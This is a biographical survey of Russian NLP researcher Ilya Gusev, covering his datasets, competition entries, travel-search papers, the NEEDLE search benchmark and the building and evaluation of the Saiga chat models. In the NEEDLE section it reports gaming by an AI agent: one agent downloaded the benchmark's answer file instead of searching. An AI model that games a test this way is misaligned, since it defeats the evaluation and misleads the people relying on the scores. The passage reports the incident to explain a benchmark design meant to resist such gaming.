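# Ilya Gusev, Russian NLP researcher and creator of the Saiga models

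## Gusev's education, employers and current work

Ilya Gusev is a researcher in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language. His best-known work is Saiga, a series of open Russian chat models that he made from models released by other developers. Before Saiga, he built datasets and software tools for Russian, and in 2024 he created PingPong, a test of how well chat models play a character.

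A language model is a program that uses the text so far to assign a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. To write, the program picks a token, appends it and repeats the calculation. The probabilities depend on millions or billions of numbers called parameters, which training gradually adjusts to reduce prediction errors. A model trained only to predict text is called a base model. If asked a question, it may well continue with three more questions, because it has only learned to continue text. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen dataset, and it can turn a base model into a chat assistant or a specialist in one task. It costs far less than the original training, so one person can do it. A benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring rule that developers use to compare models or other systems.

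### Moscow, 2018 to 2020

The earliest dated evidence of Gusev's career comes from the affiliations on his conference papers, as recorded by RusNLP, a search engine for Russian NLP research. In 2018 he published a paper on part-of-speech tagging (labelling each word as a noun, a verb and so on) with Daniil Anastasyev and Eugene Indenbom. RusNLP lists two institutions for the paper, the software company ABBYY and the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology, but does not match them to the three authors, so Gusev may have belonged to either or both. His solo papers from 2019 and 2020 list only the institute. These affiliations do not show whether he was a student or a member of staff, and his GitHub profile lists neither a degree nor an employer.

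The profile does list many of his projects, including a generator of Russian poems, an amateur-level chess engine and two systems for clustering news. It also links to an article whose Russian title means roughly "Extracting the gist of the news: Yandex's experience". He may therefore have a connection with Yandex, the Russian search company, but the link is weak evidence that he worked there.

Gusev kept publishing after 2020. His page in dblp, a computer-science bibliography, lists nine papers from 2018 to 2023, counting preprint and conference versions of the same paper once. He is the sole author of three of them.

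### Booking.com

By June 2025 Gusev was working at the travel site Booking.com, which two papers from that month list as his affiliation. He was still making Saiga models around that time. An April 2025 copy of his page on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, shows a new one uploaded within the previous few hours.

In the more ambitious of the two papers, *HotelMatch-LLM*, Askari, Stergiadis and colleagues (2025) built a hotel search model that accepts requests like "beachfront accommodations near a park". Travel sites usually make people choose a city and then tick filters instead. The model ranks hotels by their descriptions and photographs together, using dense retrieval. One language model converts the request into a vector (a list of numbers that represents its meaning), and another converts each hotel into a vector of the same length. The hotels whose vectors are closest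 in direction to the request's vector come first.

A company can compute hotel vectors long before anyone searches, but it has to compute the request's vector while the user waits. Askari and colleagues therefore used a model with 335 million parameters for the hotels and one with 110 million for the requests. The system performed badly when both models had the same learning rate, the setting that fixes how large each correction to the parameters is. The large model needed a rate a hundred times smaller than the small model's.

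The hotels in the dataset have about 45 photos each, but the rival systems accept only one. To use them all, HotelMatch-LLM divides each photo into a grid of 49 patches and turns each patch into a vector with CLIP, an existing image model. It then averages the vectors at each grid position across all of a hotel's photos. This always produces 49 vectors, however many photos there are, and they enter the larger language model along with the hotel's description.

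Most of the training aimed to bring requests closer to suitable hotels than to unsuitable ones. Two smaller tasks were filling in city and country names that the researchers had blanked out of the descriptions and predicting which of 120 facilities, such as a pool or a balcony, appear in the photos.

Askari and colleagues scored the system by mean reciprocal rank over the first ten results (MRR@10). A request scores 1 if the first relevant hotel is at the top of the list, 1/2 if it is second, 1/3 if it is third, and so on, or 0 if the top ten contain no relevant hotel. The metric is the average over all requests. The main test used 1,000 requests that a language model had reworded from anonymised real ones. HotelMatch-LLM reached 0.681, while the best competitor, a retrieval model called MARVEL that the team had fine-tuned on the same task, reached 0.603. Without the photographs, HotelMatch-LLM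 fell to 0.595, slightly below MARVEL, so its advantage depends on them. Using the small model for requests reduced quality by almost nothing. Using the large model for both requests and hotels gave 0.687 and raised the time per request from about 19 to 25 milliseconds.

It is less certain how well these scores reflect what travellers want, because OpenAI's GPT-4o decided which hotels counted as relevant in both training and testing. In a check on 100 requests, GPT-4o's judgments from a written list of facilities agreed closely with its judgments from photos (a correlation of 0.95). This supports using lists instead of photos, but it only compares GPT-4o with itself. Askari and colleagues relied on earlier studies for agreement with human judges, and they acknowledged that errors in the synthetic labels would carry over into the model.

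Gusev worked on a second travel paper, *Speed Without Sacrifice* (Zagyva, Stergiadis and colleagues, 2025), with three of his co-authors from the June papers and three other people. They combined two ways of making a language model answer faster and tested them on trip planning, search filters and descriptions of accommodation.

One of these is Medusa, which can produce several tokens in a single run through the model instead of the usual one. *Medusa* (2024) introduced extra output layers, called heads, that guess the tokens further ahead while the model is producing the next one. The model then checks several guesses in one run and keeps those that pass. In the original experiments, on chat models of 7 and 13 billion parameters, Medusa-1, which trains only the heads, more than doubled the speed. Medusa-2, which trains the model along with the heads, was faster still. Zagyva and colleagues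 started from base models instead of chat models and reduced the training for Medusa-2 to a single stage.

The other technique is knowledge distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to reproduce the output of a large "teacher". The teacher was Llama-3.1-70B (70 billion parameters) and the student was TinyLlama (1.1 billion). Together, the two techniques cut latency, the user's wait for an answer, by a factor of 10 to 20 while keeping the teacher's quality. If Medusa contributes a factor of two or three, as in the earlier experiments, most of the gain must come from the student's size. A student this small can match its teacher on a few narrow tasks after seeing many examples of them, but that is no reason to expect the same in open conversation.

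The remaining paper deals with a humbler difficulty: a summary has to fit into a box on a phone screen. Stergiadis, Belligoli and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Summarization Length Through EOS Token Weighting*, began from how a model learns to stop. Every training text finishes with an end marker (EOS), which the model must predict like any other token. In the usual training objective, the loss, every token counts equally, so in a summary of 60 tokens the end marker supplies one sixtieth of the lesson. They counted it *W* times instead:

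$$L = -\frac{1}{N+W-1}\sum_{n=1}^{N} w_n \log p_n$$

Here *N* is the number of tokens, $p_n$ is the probability the model gave to the correct token at position *n*, and the weight $w_n$ is *W* for the end marker and 1 for every other token. The fraction in front keeps the overall size of the loss steady. With *W* = 10, the marker's share in the 60-token example rises from under 2% to about 14%. The method doesn't change the model's architecture, so it is easy to apply when fine-tuning an existing model.

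Stergiadis and colleagues tested it on news articles with a limit of 250 characters. The share of summaries over the limit fell from 9.8% to 5.4% for T5-base, an older and fairly small model, and from 7.6% to 1.8% for Llama-2-7B. Overlap with the reference summaries hardly changed for either model, though Llama's score on a second quality measure, based on similarity of meaning, fell slightly. Raising *W* to 1,000 eliminated Llama's overlong summaries but badly damaged the text. GPT-4o, which received the limit only as an instruction, exceeded it 77% of the time. This reflects its ability to count characters on request more than its ability to summarise, since the two smaller models had trained on examples of the right length.

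In another variant, each request stated its own length limit. Weighting the end marker more heavily again reduced T5-base's overruns on one news collection, from 37.2% to 18.6%, but made overruns slightly more frequent for both models on a second. Stergiadis and colleagues suspected that the models had already learned to be brief from the many very short summaries in the second collection.

Gusev's contribution to the three projects is hard to judge. He is the third of four authors on the hotel paper, the sixth of seven on the speed paper and the last of four on the summary paper, which gives little reason to credit him with the central idea of any of them.

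### Keenable

By June 2026, Gusev's Hugging Face page listed him as a member of the organisation Keenable AI. Keenable builds a web index and search service for AI agents, programs in which a language model works through a task in many steps, using tools. Andrey Styskin, a former head of Yandex's search business, and Matthias Petri founded the company after building search infrastructure together at Amazon, according to lead investor Accel's announcement, *Our Seed Investment in Keenable* (Loginov, 2026).

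Besides his membership on a website, which would prove little by itself, Gusev is the first-named author, ahead of both founders, of a post on Keenable's site that Plushcap (2026), a catalogue of company blogs, dates to August 2026. The post gives him no job title. It describes a benchmark for search engines, and Gusev, Petri and Styskin, in *NEEDLE*, started from the ways existing benchmarks fail. An agent with web access can find the test itself, and in one recorded run the agent downloaded the file of correct answers instead of searching. In another, the model named the album it was supposed to find before running any search, evidently from memory.

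NEEDLE counters this by replacing its questions every day or every hour. They cover news, company finances, scientific papers, American law and obscure names taken from agents' search logs. An automatic judge rates the results each engine returns. The benchmark then combines the best results from all the engines and scores each engine as a percentage of what that combined set achieves. Over one week, Keenable scored 75%, its rival Exa 74%, Perplexity 59% and Google, accessed through an intermediary, 53%.

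Gusev and colleagues also looked for engines that secretly draw on the same index. Repeatedly returning the same irrelevant pages is much stronger evidence of a shared index than returning the same relevant ones, because good engines often agree on those independently. On the post's chart of overlapping results, Brave shares 89% with You, another search service, while Keenable shares between 2% and 8% with each of the other engines.

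Keenable's one-point lead over Exa doesn't show much, because Keenable created the benchmark. Its lead over Google is wide enough to be meaningful, at least for the kinds of query Keenable chose. Changing the questions stops an engine from memorising answers, but its builders can still tune it to those kinds of query. Keenable improved very fast on one of them, the search for scientific papers, going from 10 percentage points behind Google on 9 July to almost 33 ahead on 18 August, measured by the share of the wanted papers that appear in the first ten results. The code is public, so a competitor who doubts the figures can rerun the comparison with other questions.

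## Datasets and tools for Russian text, 2018 to 2023

A researcher building a program to summarise news needs a large collection of articles with good summaries, and a baseline, the score of a simple method that a new one has to beat. By 2020 English had several such collections, but Russian had only headlines, as Gusev (2020) pointed out in *Dataset for Automatic Summarization of Russian News*. Some other tasks, such as recognising that two articles describe the same event, had no public Russian data. Gusev filled several of these gaps, usually by releasing data, code and baseline scores together so that others could train a model on the same texts and compare it with his.

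### Word forms, stress and verse

Russian words change their endings far more than English ones do, so a program has many more forms to recognise. A standard English collection for part-of-speech tagging uses 45 tags, while Syntagrus, a Russian one, uses 908. Anastasyev, Gusev and Indenbom (2018), in *Improving part-of-speech tagging via multi-task learning...*, described a tagger that works from a word's letters, so it can handle words that weren't in its training data. Adding a dictionary's estimates of how often each word is a noun, a verb and so on raised accuracy on Syntagrus from 95.4% to 97.0% but made no difference in English. The final version started from a tagger already trained on another Russian collection and reached 98.3%, with about 40% fewer errors than without that earlier training. In English, the tagger reached 97.5%, slightly below the best published result.

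Gusev also released rnnmorph, a library that does this kind of grammatical analysis for Russian. Two other tools on his GitHub profile relate to verse. One, russ, finds the stressed syllable of a word, which ordinary Russian spelling doesn't mark. The other, rupo, analyses and generates poems.

### From headlines to Gazeta

Gavrilov, Kalaidin and Malykh (2019) noted in *Self-Attentive Model for Headline Generation* that training data for headline writing is practically endless, since nearly every news article has a headline. Names were harder to handle because many models of the time chose words from a fixed vocabulary, and news articles constantly mention people and companies outside it. In *Importance of Copying Mechanism for News Headline Generation*, Gusev (2019) used CopyNet, an existing design that can either produce a token from the vocabulary or copy one from the article. He also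 split words into frequent fragments, which often separates a Russian ending from its stem.

He scored the results with ROUGE, a standard measure that counts how much wording a generated text shares with one written by a person. ROUGE-1 counts single words, ROUGE-2 counts pairs of adjacent words, and ROUGE-L looks for the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Suppose a person wrote "police freed the journalist on Friday" and the program writes "on Friday police released the journalist". Five of the six words match, so ROUGE-1 is 5/6, or 0.83. Two of the five word pairs match ("the journalist" and "on Friday"), so ROUGE-2 is 0.40. The longest shared series is "police", "the", "journalist", three words of six, so ROUGE-L is 0.50. When the texts differ in length, the score combines precision *P*, the matching share of the program's text, with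 recall *R*, the matching share of the human text:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Researchers usually multiply the result by 100. "Released" does not add to the score here, although it means the same as "freed". In Russian, the right noun with the wrong ending does not add to the score either.

Gusev trained his summarisation models on articles from the news agency RIA Novosti. The ability to copy words from the source article helped most on unfamiliar material. Of two word-based models of equal size, the one that could copy had a mean ROUGE score 3.5 points higher on other RIA articles and 8.6 points higher on articles from a different site, Lenta.ru. On the hidden test of a competition, his largest model scored 23.0, compared with 19.5 for using the article's first sentence. He knew of no other entrant who had beaten that baseline. The code is in summarus, his library of summarisation models.

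A headline is a poor substitute for a summary. Editors want people to open the article, so a headline may withhold the main point, while a summary has to state it and add the necessary details. Nikolich and Puchkova (2021) stressed this difference in *Fine-tuning GPT-3 for Russian Text Summarization*.

To collect real summaries, Gusev needed a site whose staff wrote them and whose terms let him republish them. Many agencies restricted publication and tended not to answer letters. Gazeta.ru explicitly allowed non-commercial use, and a small share of its articles carried a summary in the description tag of the page's code. He downloaded everything up to March 2020 and then removed:

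- articles from before June 2010, when the tag held something other than a summary
- summaries of fewer than 15 or more than 85 words, and articles of more than 1,500
- pairs with a word overlap below 30% or above 92%, which were either not summaries or straight copies.

The final dataset has 63,435 pairs of articles and summaries. The articles average about 770 words and the summaries about 50. Gusev used the oldest 52,400 pairs for training, the next 5,265 for tuning and the newest 5,770 for testing.

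He then compared extractive methods, which select sentences from the article, with abstractive methods, which write new text. Gusev fine-tuned the most advanced model in the comparison, mBART, on the new dataset. It had already been trained to repair damaged passages in 25 languages.

| Method | How it works | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First three sentences | Copies the opening | 31.0 | 13.4 | 26.3 |
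| LSA | Selects sentences that represent the main topics | 19.3 | 5.0 | 15.0 |
| TextRank | Selects sentences that share many words with the others | 21.4 | 6.3 | 16.4 |
| LexRank | Does the same, but gives rare words more weight | 23.7 | 7.8 | 19.9 |
| SummaRuNNer | Selects sentences with a trained neural network | 31.6 | 13.7 | 27.1 |
| Pointer-generator, best version | Writes new text and can copy words | 30.2 | 12.9 | 26.0 |
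| mBART | Writes new text | 32.1 | 14.2 | 27.9 |
| Oracle | Selects sentences after seeing the human summary | 44.3 | 22.7 | 39.4 |

mBART came first, but only 1.1 ROUGE-1 points ahead of the article's own opening. It also copied heavily. On a measure of the longest stretch of wording shared with the article, its summaries scored 0.50 and the human ones 0.12.

Gusev also asked workers on Toloka, Yandex's crowdsourcing platform, to compare mBART's summaries of 1,000 articles with the human ones. Nine people judged each pair, and mBART's summary won in 735. Gusev didn't take this as proof that mBART wrote better than journalists, because Gazeta.ru's summaries were often provocative and subjective, and the workers tended to like mBART's detailed extracts.

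Nikolich and Puchkova used Gazeta the following year to fine-tune a small version of ruGPT3, a Russian text generator, and compared it with Gusev's mBART. Their model scored much lower on ROUGE-1 (11.4 against 32.1) but higher on BERTScore (0.89 against 0.73), which compares words by meaning instead of spelling. They considered BERTScore the better measure, but their own examples make this hard to accept. The model's summary of an article about the first reviews of Netflix's *The Witcher* wrongly described the show as an NBC series with Benedict Cumberbatch in the lead role.

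### Sorting the news into events

In November 2019 the messaging company Telegram held a two-week contest to build a news aggregator. Gusev's tgcontest, a news clustering system in C++, was the entry of a team called Mindful Squirrel. Each program had to pick out English and Russian articles, discard whatever wasn't news, sort the rest by topic, group articles about the same event and rank the groups. It also had to process 1,000 articles a minute on an eight-core machine without a network connection. According to the team's account in Towards Data Science, *News Aggregator in 2 weeks*, these limits ruled out large models such as BERT, a Google language model for analysing text.

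Mindful Squirrel used fastText, a fast library that represents words as vectors, and spent $60 on labelled examples. To group articles, the team cut them in half and trained a small network to recognise which halves belonged together. This training needed no human labels and taught the network to give similar texts similar vectors. The program then grouped articles whose vectors were close. The team knew this could put articles with little in common in the same group, because if A was close to B and B to C, all three ended up together.

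In early 2020 Telegram awarded the entry one of three third prizes, worth €6,500, plus €2,800 in bonuses. The team won the second round later that year, according to *News Aggregator from Scratch in 2 Weeks* (2020), a post by the third-place winner, who had reused the team's method for producing text vectors. The post calls the team "my Yandex ex-colleagues", which makes it more likely that Gusev worked at Yandex. In preliminary tests Telegram (2020) gave the winning program 97 out of 100 for recognising Russian news but 59 for grouping it, and the judges later complained of missing top stories and headlines that didn't fit. Gusev's profile also lists purano, a news clustering system in Python.

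The contest left a large public archive of articles, but nobody had labelled which ones covered the same event. Gusev and Smurov (2021) labelled part of it for a competition described in *Russian News Clustering and Headline Selection Shared Task*. Toloka workers compared pairs of articles from three days in May 2020, using the rule of thumb that two articles cover the same event if their headlines are interchangeable. Five workers judged each pair, and Gusev and Smurov kept those on which at least four agreed. To avoid legal trouble, they published only the articles' web addresses and the labels, which anyone can match to Telegram's archive.

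| Track | Data | Measure | Baseline | Best entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event detection | 31,807 article pairs | F1 for same-event pairs | 93.7 | 96.0 |
| Headline selection | 11,341 headline pairs | Weighted accuracy | 81.1 | 85.4 |
| Headline generation | 1,035 groups of articles | Mean ROUGE | 44.9 | 38.7 |

The event-detection baseline used a model trained to write headlines. The model encoded the text it used from each article as a single vector, and the distance between two vectors indicated whether the articles matched. The top two entries, tied at 96.0, used versions of BERT to classify pairs of articles. This method is accurate but slow, because a day with 20,000 articles contains about 200 million pairs. The best entry that computed one vector per article did nearly as well, at 95.5, which Gusev and Smurov called arguably the main lesson of the competition.

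For headline selection, workers chose the more informative of two headlines and marked headlines down for emotion, wordiness and withheld details. Only one entry clearly beat the baseline. The generation track lasted barely a week and drew two entrants, neither of whom beat the baseline, so Gusev and Smurov considered it inconclusive. They admitted that they should have found unseen articles for it before announcing the competition. The hidden part of the event-detection test was also mistakenly a copy of the public part at first, so entrants had to submit again.

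### Causes and refutations

*HeadlineCause* (Gusev and Tikhonov, 2021) is a dataset of headline pairs about events and their consequences, which are easy to confuse because they often involve the same people and places. In the dataset, one headline causes another if the second event could not have happened without the first. For example, a headline about Oklahoma buying a malaria drug causes one about the governor defending the purchase. A causal pair is a refutation if the second headline makes the first irrelevant, as when Microsoft denies a reported takeover.

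Ten Toloka workers judged each pair of headlines and chose among seven answers: the same event, causation in either direction, refutation in either direction, some other link, or none. Gusev and Tikhonov kept pairs on which at least seven workers agreed. When they merged the answers into three (A causes B, B causes A, neither), 5,416 English and 9,553 Russian pairs remained, about a quarter of them causal. English workers agreed much less often, perhaps because many were not native speakers and the headlines contained more unfamiliar names. The labelling cost $2,173, and workers earned an estimated $1.13 an hour. Gusev and Tikhonov had raised the rate from 45 cents, which was below Russia's minimum wage, for ethical reasons.

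They then fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual relative of BERT. It separated causal from non-causal pairs with a ROC AUC of about 96% in both languages, meaning that it would score a random causal pair above a random non-causal one 96% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A baseline that used only word frequencies reached 62% in English and 71% in Russian, so vocabulary alone is a weak guide. The model was worse at identifying which headline was the cause. When the researchers swapped the headlines of a causal pair, the model should have reversed its answer, but it failed to do so for 22% of the English pairs and 12% of the Russian ones. The 96% also overstates how well the model would do in everyday use, because the dataset leaves out pairs on which the workers were divided, and the model did worse as agreement fell.

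Collecting refutations was one of the project's main goals, but the seven-answer version contains only 95 in English and 253 in Russian. Gusev and Tikhonov acknowledged that they had not reached this goal.

### Editing instead of rewriting

Detoxification means rewording an abusive message in neutral language while keeping its meaning. A website could suggest the neutral version to the writer instead of deleting the message. In *Methods for Detoxification of Texts for the Russian Language* (2021), Dementieva, Moskovskiy and colleagues presented the first study of detoxification for Russian. They compared a model that rewrites the whole sentence with one that replaces single words, and neither was better on every measure.

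Gusev (2022), in *Russian Texts Detoxification with Levenshtein Editing*, adapted an English system called LEWIS that works in two steps:

1. A tagger marks which words to keep, delete or replace and where to insert new ones. It learned from 11,090 pairs of toxic and neutral sentences, using the edits that turn the first into the second.
2. A generator receives the original sentence along with a copy that has gaps in it, and fills the gaps. Gusev fine-tuned it from a Russian version of T5, a model whose original training consisted of filling gaps.

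The tagger's output required no new words for 27% of the test sentences, so the program could skip the second step and save computing time.

In the RUSSE Detox competition, human judges rated 82.4% of the system's sentences as non-toxic, the best result of any entry, compared with 88.8% of human-written versions. The system preserved meaning less well than the organisers' baseline, a T5 model that rewrote the whole sentence, scoring 79.1% for similarity to the original against the baseline's 82.2%. It was also less fluent, and its combined score was 58.2, against 60.6 for the baseline. In one failure, it reduced a complaint that Russia's carpenters were terrible to "the carpenters in Russia".

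Automatic measures had ranked the two systems the other way round, 65.8 to 59.3. Gusev also tried using such measures to choose among several candidate sentences. This raised the automatic scores but not the human ratings, because the generator was producing sentences that the measures scored too highly.

*Multilingual and Explainable Text Detoxification with Parallel Corpora* (2024) later supported the idea of local edits, finding in a comparison of nine languages that they are generally enough. In Russian, 71% of toxic phrases needed rephrasing and only 23% needed deletion, so good replacements matter a great deal. Gusev had traced most of his system's problems to the generator that supplies these replacements.

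Babakov, Dale and colleagues (2023), with Gusev as third author, applied the same scheme to English in *Don't lose the message while paraphrasing*. They wanted to make a booking assistant's sentences informal without losing a name, time or address, and built a test set of 1,100 sentence pairs with these details marked. When given the details in advance, their program kept all of them. It scored 0.46 on a combined measure of style, meaning, preserved details and fluency, compared with 0.41 for LEWIS and 0.40 for the best method that didn't work by editing. The program sticks to the structure of the original sentence, so Babakov and colleagues recommended it mainly for uses such as ordering a pizza, where exact details matter more than natural phrasing.

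## Building the Saiga models

By early 2023 Gusev was collecting text to train a Russian base model, though he saw no prospect of training one on it soon. He published the collection, which holds between 10 and 100 million documents, on Hugging Face as *rulm*. In March an old acquaintance, Alexander Kukushkin, offered to help him and Aleksandr Nikolich, who had fine-tuned ruGPT3 on the Gazeta dataset two years earlier. Gusev described what followed in an article for Habr, a Russian technology site. Prog.world published a machine translation in English, *How to (Quickly) Make a Russian Local ChatGPT*.

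### From base model to instruction data

The three turned to fine-tuning other people's models on an instruction dataset, a collection of requests paired with good answers. They first planned to automatically convert existing NLP datasets into this form, as Google had done for its Flan models. Then Gusev reread the Flan paper, whose results suggested that small models would benefit little, and the largest Russian model he knew of had only 760 million parameters. OpenAI had reported gains at every size for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, but people had written its training answers by hand, which was expensive.

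Stanford's Alpaca, released that same month, offered a cheap substitute. It followed a method called Self-Instruct, which used GPT-3 to generate many more requests and answers from 175 human-written samples, then fine-tuned GPT-3 on the result. Stanford's researchers instead used such data to fine-tune LLaMA, an open model from Meta, which transferred a closed model's answering style to an open one.

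Gusev's team did the same in Russian. They used gpt-3.5-turbo, the cheaper model behind ChatGPT, and sent each task as a separate request. The first batch took four days, and the dataset eventually reached about 30,000 examples. The models they trained on it, including ruGPT and two multilingual ones, were acceptable but unremarkable.

People who tried them asked for a LLaMA version. Gusev expected little from it, because Meta had filtered out almost all non-English text from the training data. The main exception was Wikipedia in 20 languages, so Russian made up less than 1% of the text. But LLaMA did better than every Russian base model available at the time. Meta had trained it on an unusually large amount of text for an open model, and its tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, happened to handle Russian words fairly well.

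A later experiment supports Gusev's finding. In *Accessible Russian large language models*, Kosenko, Kuratov and Zharikova (2023) tested several models fine-tuned on Saiga data, using multiple-choice questions in Russian on 57 subjects. They used existing fine-tuned versions of LLaMA and trained the others themselves. LLaMA-2 with 13 billion parameters answered 42.6% of the questions correctly. ruGPT-3.5, a mainly Russian model of the same size, answered 26.8% correctly, barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

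By then Saiga's training data consisted of seven datasets. These included the original requests, more complicated versions of them, whole conversations generated with gpt-3.5-turbo, chats that ChatGPT users had shared, role-playing dialogues, and messages written by volunteers for the OpenAssistant project.

### Fitting the work onto one graphics card

By Gusev's rule of thumb, a model stored at 16 bits per parameter takes 2 GB of memory per billion parameters, so a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 14 GB. Ordinary training also stores a gradient for each parameter, the number that determines its next correction. At 16 bits, the gradients take another 14 GB. The total of about 28 GB exceeds the 24 GB on a high-end consumer graphics card, and the training algorithm needs more memory to store other values.

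LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, avoids most of this by freezing the original model and training small added matrices. For a frozen matrix *W*, it learns two narrow matrices, *B* and *A*, whose product has the same shape as *W*:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If *W* has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If *B* has only 16 columns and *A* only 16 rows, together they contain 131,072, less than 1% as many. Only the numbers in *A* and *B* need gradients. The added matrices for Gusev's first 7-billion-parameter Saiga, *saiga_7b_lora*, are stored in a 67.2 MB file, about half a percent the size of the original model. That size is consistent with one such pair of matrices at four places in each of LLaMA's 32 layers, at four bytes per number.

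A model with 13 billion parameters takes 26 GB at 16 bits, too much for the same card even with LoRA. Quantization reduces this by storing each number with fewer bits. At 8 bits, the frozen model takes about 13 GB, which leaves 11 GB for everything else. The team still trained the LoRA matrices at 16 bits.

The simplest kind of 8-bit quantization divides every number by a common scale and rounds the result to a whole number between −127 and 127. If the largest value is 0.5, the scale is 0.5/127, or about 0.004, and a value of 0.2 becomes 0.201 when converted back. But if a single value of 50 appears, the scale grows a hundredfold, and 0.2 becomes 0.39. Such outliers occur in a language model's intermediate results. LLM.int8(), a method from 2022, handles them separately at higher precision. Its inventors had built it into the standard Hugging Face software, so Gusev could switch it on with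 one line of code.

Someone else's run confirms that this works on home equipment. The developer of *ruGPT-3.5-13B / Saiga2* on Hugging Face trained LoRA matrices for a 13-billion-parameter model on Gusev's datasets, using a single RTX 4090, a 24 GB gaming card. Training used 18.2 GB of memory and took just under 17 hours.

Quantization also helps people run a finished model. Georgi Gerganov's program llama.cpp runs models on an ordinary processor, and Kukushkin wrote *rulm-api* to serve Saiga with it. Gusev paid for the public demonstrations himself, so most of them used this method and ran without a graphics card. The 8-bit version of *saiga_yandexgpt_8b_gguf*, a later Saiga with 8 billion parameters, needs 9 GB of RAM.

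### The 2023 comparison with ChatGPT

Gusev tested his models against gpt-3.5-turbo on 176 tasks. Five Toloka workers looked at each pair of answers. The last column below counts a draw as half a win.

| Model | Starting model | Wins | Draws | Losses | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GigaSaiga | ruGPT-3.5 13B | 41 | 4 | 131 | 24% |
| Saiga 2 7B | LLaMA-2 | 53 | 7 | 116 | 32% |
| Saiga 7B | LLaMA | 58 | 6 | 112 | 35% |
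| Saiga 13B | LLaMA | 63 | 10 | 103 | 39% |
| Saiga 30B | LLaMA | 67 | 6 | 103 | 40% |
| Saiga 2 13B | LLaMA-2 | 70 | 11 | 95 | 43% |
| Saiga 2 70B | LLaMA-2 | 91 | 10 | 75 | 55% |

The largest model won more often than it lost, but 176 tasks are too few to establish a lead. Without the draws, it won 91 of 166 comparisons. Two equally good models would win 83 each on average, with a standard deviation of

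$$\sqrt{166 \times 0.5 \times 0.5} \approx 6.4$$

The result is eight wins, or 1.2 standard deviations, above an even split. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in about one test in four. The smallest LLaMA version scored more than four standard deviations below an even split, so it was clearly worse than gpt-3.5-turbo.

On Russian SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, the 70-billion-parameter Saiga scored 64.3% without seeing any examples, against 68.2% for ChatGPT. Gusev concluded from the two tests that this model was about as good as ChatGPT-3.5 but inconvenient to use because of its size, even after quantization. That seems fair, though the SuperGLUE result suggests it was slightly worse. He also found that ordinary LLaMA models did as well as Saiga when he fine-tuned both on the SuperGLUE tasks. The instruction data that taught Saiga to answer requests apparently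 added little to its command of Russian.

The smaller versions look weaker on another test. Kosenko and colleagues used a Russian translation of MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 gives answers to two successive questions a score out of 10. The 13-billion-parameter Saiga 2 averaged 5.04 and ChatGPT averaged 8.07. Saiga's score fell from 5.96 on the first question to 4.12 on the second.

### The licensing objection

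Gusev released the Saiga data under a Creative Commons licence that permits commercial use. Kosenko and colleagues objected that he couldn't grant that permission alone, because OpenAI's terms forbid using its models' output to train commercial models. A company that built a product on Saiga would therefore take a legal risk. Meta also didn't allow commercial use of the first LLaMA, though it did allow it for LLaMA-2.

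They assembled a replacement from three openly licensed English datasets, written by people or generated without closed models, and translated it with an open translation model. This model translated the keywords in code and sometimes repeated one phrase endlessly, so they removed the damaged dialogues by hand. They also added the English originals so that models trained on the data wouldn't forget English. The final dataset had 250,877 dialogues.

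| Starting model | MT-Bench, Saiga data | MT-Bench, cleared data | Russian questions, Saiga data | Russian questions, cleared data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 3.65 | 3.20 | 30.2% | 28.6% |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 4.19 | 3.51 | 35.9% | 29.7% |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 5.04 | 3.64 | 42.6% | 38.9% |
| XGLM 4.5B | 2.35 | 2.18 | 24.9% | 25.6% |
| ruGPT-3.5 13B | 3.23 | 2.18 | 26.8% | 24.1% |

With the strongest starting model, training on the cleared data instead of Saiga's lowered the MT-Bench score by more than a quarter, so Kosenko and colleagues were generous in calling the results comparable. GPT-4, the judge, may have favoured answers that resembled those of OpenAI's models. But the multiple-choice questions had no judge, and Saiga's data still produced better results for every model except XGLM, which scored close to chance with either dataset. The legal objection to Saiga's data remains, and a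 company that needs a clear licence may accept the lower scores.

The same experiments support Gusev's choice of LoRA. Training all of XGLM's parameters took four times as much memory as using LoRA and produced an MT-Bench score of 2.15, compared with 2.18 for LoRA. However, XGLM is a weak model, and the researchers lacked the resources to repeat the comparison on a better one.

### Later versions and preference optimization

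Gusev kept moving his recipe to newer models as other developers released them. These are the versions after LLaMA-2 in his Hugging Face collection, *Saiga*, as it stood in 2025:

| Starting model | Developer | Parameters | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Mistral AI | 7 billion | By February 2024 |
| Llama 3 | Meta | 8 billion | April 2024 |
| Gemma 2 | Google | 9 billion | By July 2024 |
| T-lite | T-Tech | 8 billion | By July 2024 |
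| Mistral Nemo | Mistral AI | 12 billion | October 2024 |
| YandexGPT 5 Lite | Yandex | 8 billion | March 2025 |
| Gemma 3 | Google | 12 billion | April 2025 |

Gusev's task changed with the model he started from. In 2023 he had to turn a base model into an assistant. For Llama 3 he started from Meta's chat version, which could already answer requests, and improved its Russian. The YandexGPT version started from a base model again, according to Featherless' *IlyaGusev/saiga_yandexgpt_8b* (2025). Some later versions start from copies of models that other developers had altered to refuse fewer requests.

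Unlike ordinary fine-tuning, which shows a model only good answers, preference optimization also shows it worse ones so that it learns which to favour. The method first appears in *IlyaGusev/saiga_llama3_8b* (2024), a description of the Llama 3 version by the hosting company Featherless. It mentions KTO, a variant that needs only a good or bad label for each answer, so the training data doesn't have to contain matched pairs.

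For Mistral Nemo, Gusev used SimPO, according to Featherless' *IlyaGusev/saiga_nemo_12b* (2024). SimPO does work with pairs. For a request *x* with a better answer $y_w$ and a worse answer $y_l$, it minimises

$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log p(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log p(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

Here *p* is the probability the model gives to an answer, |*y*| is the answer's length in tokens, and σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the better answer becomes more probable than the worse one, and γ sets the target margin. Each extra token lowers an answer's total probability, so without dividing by length, the comparison would depend heavily on which answer was shorter. The constant β controls how strongly a difference between the answers affects the loss.

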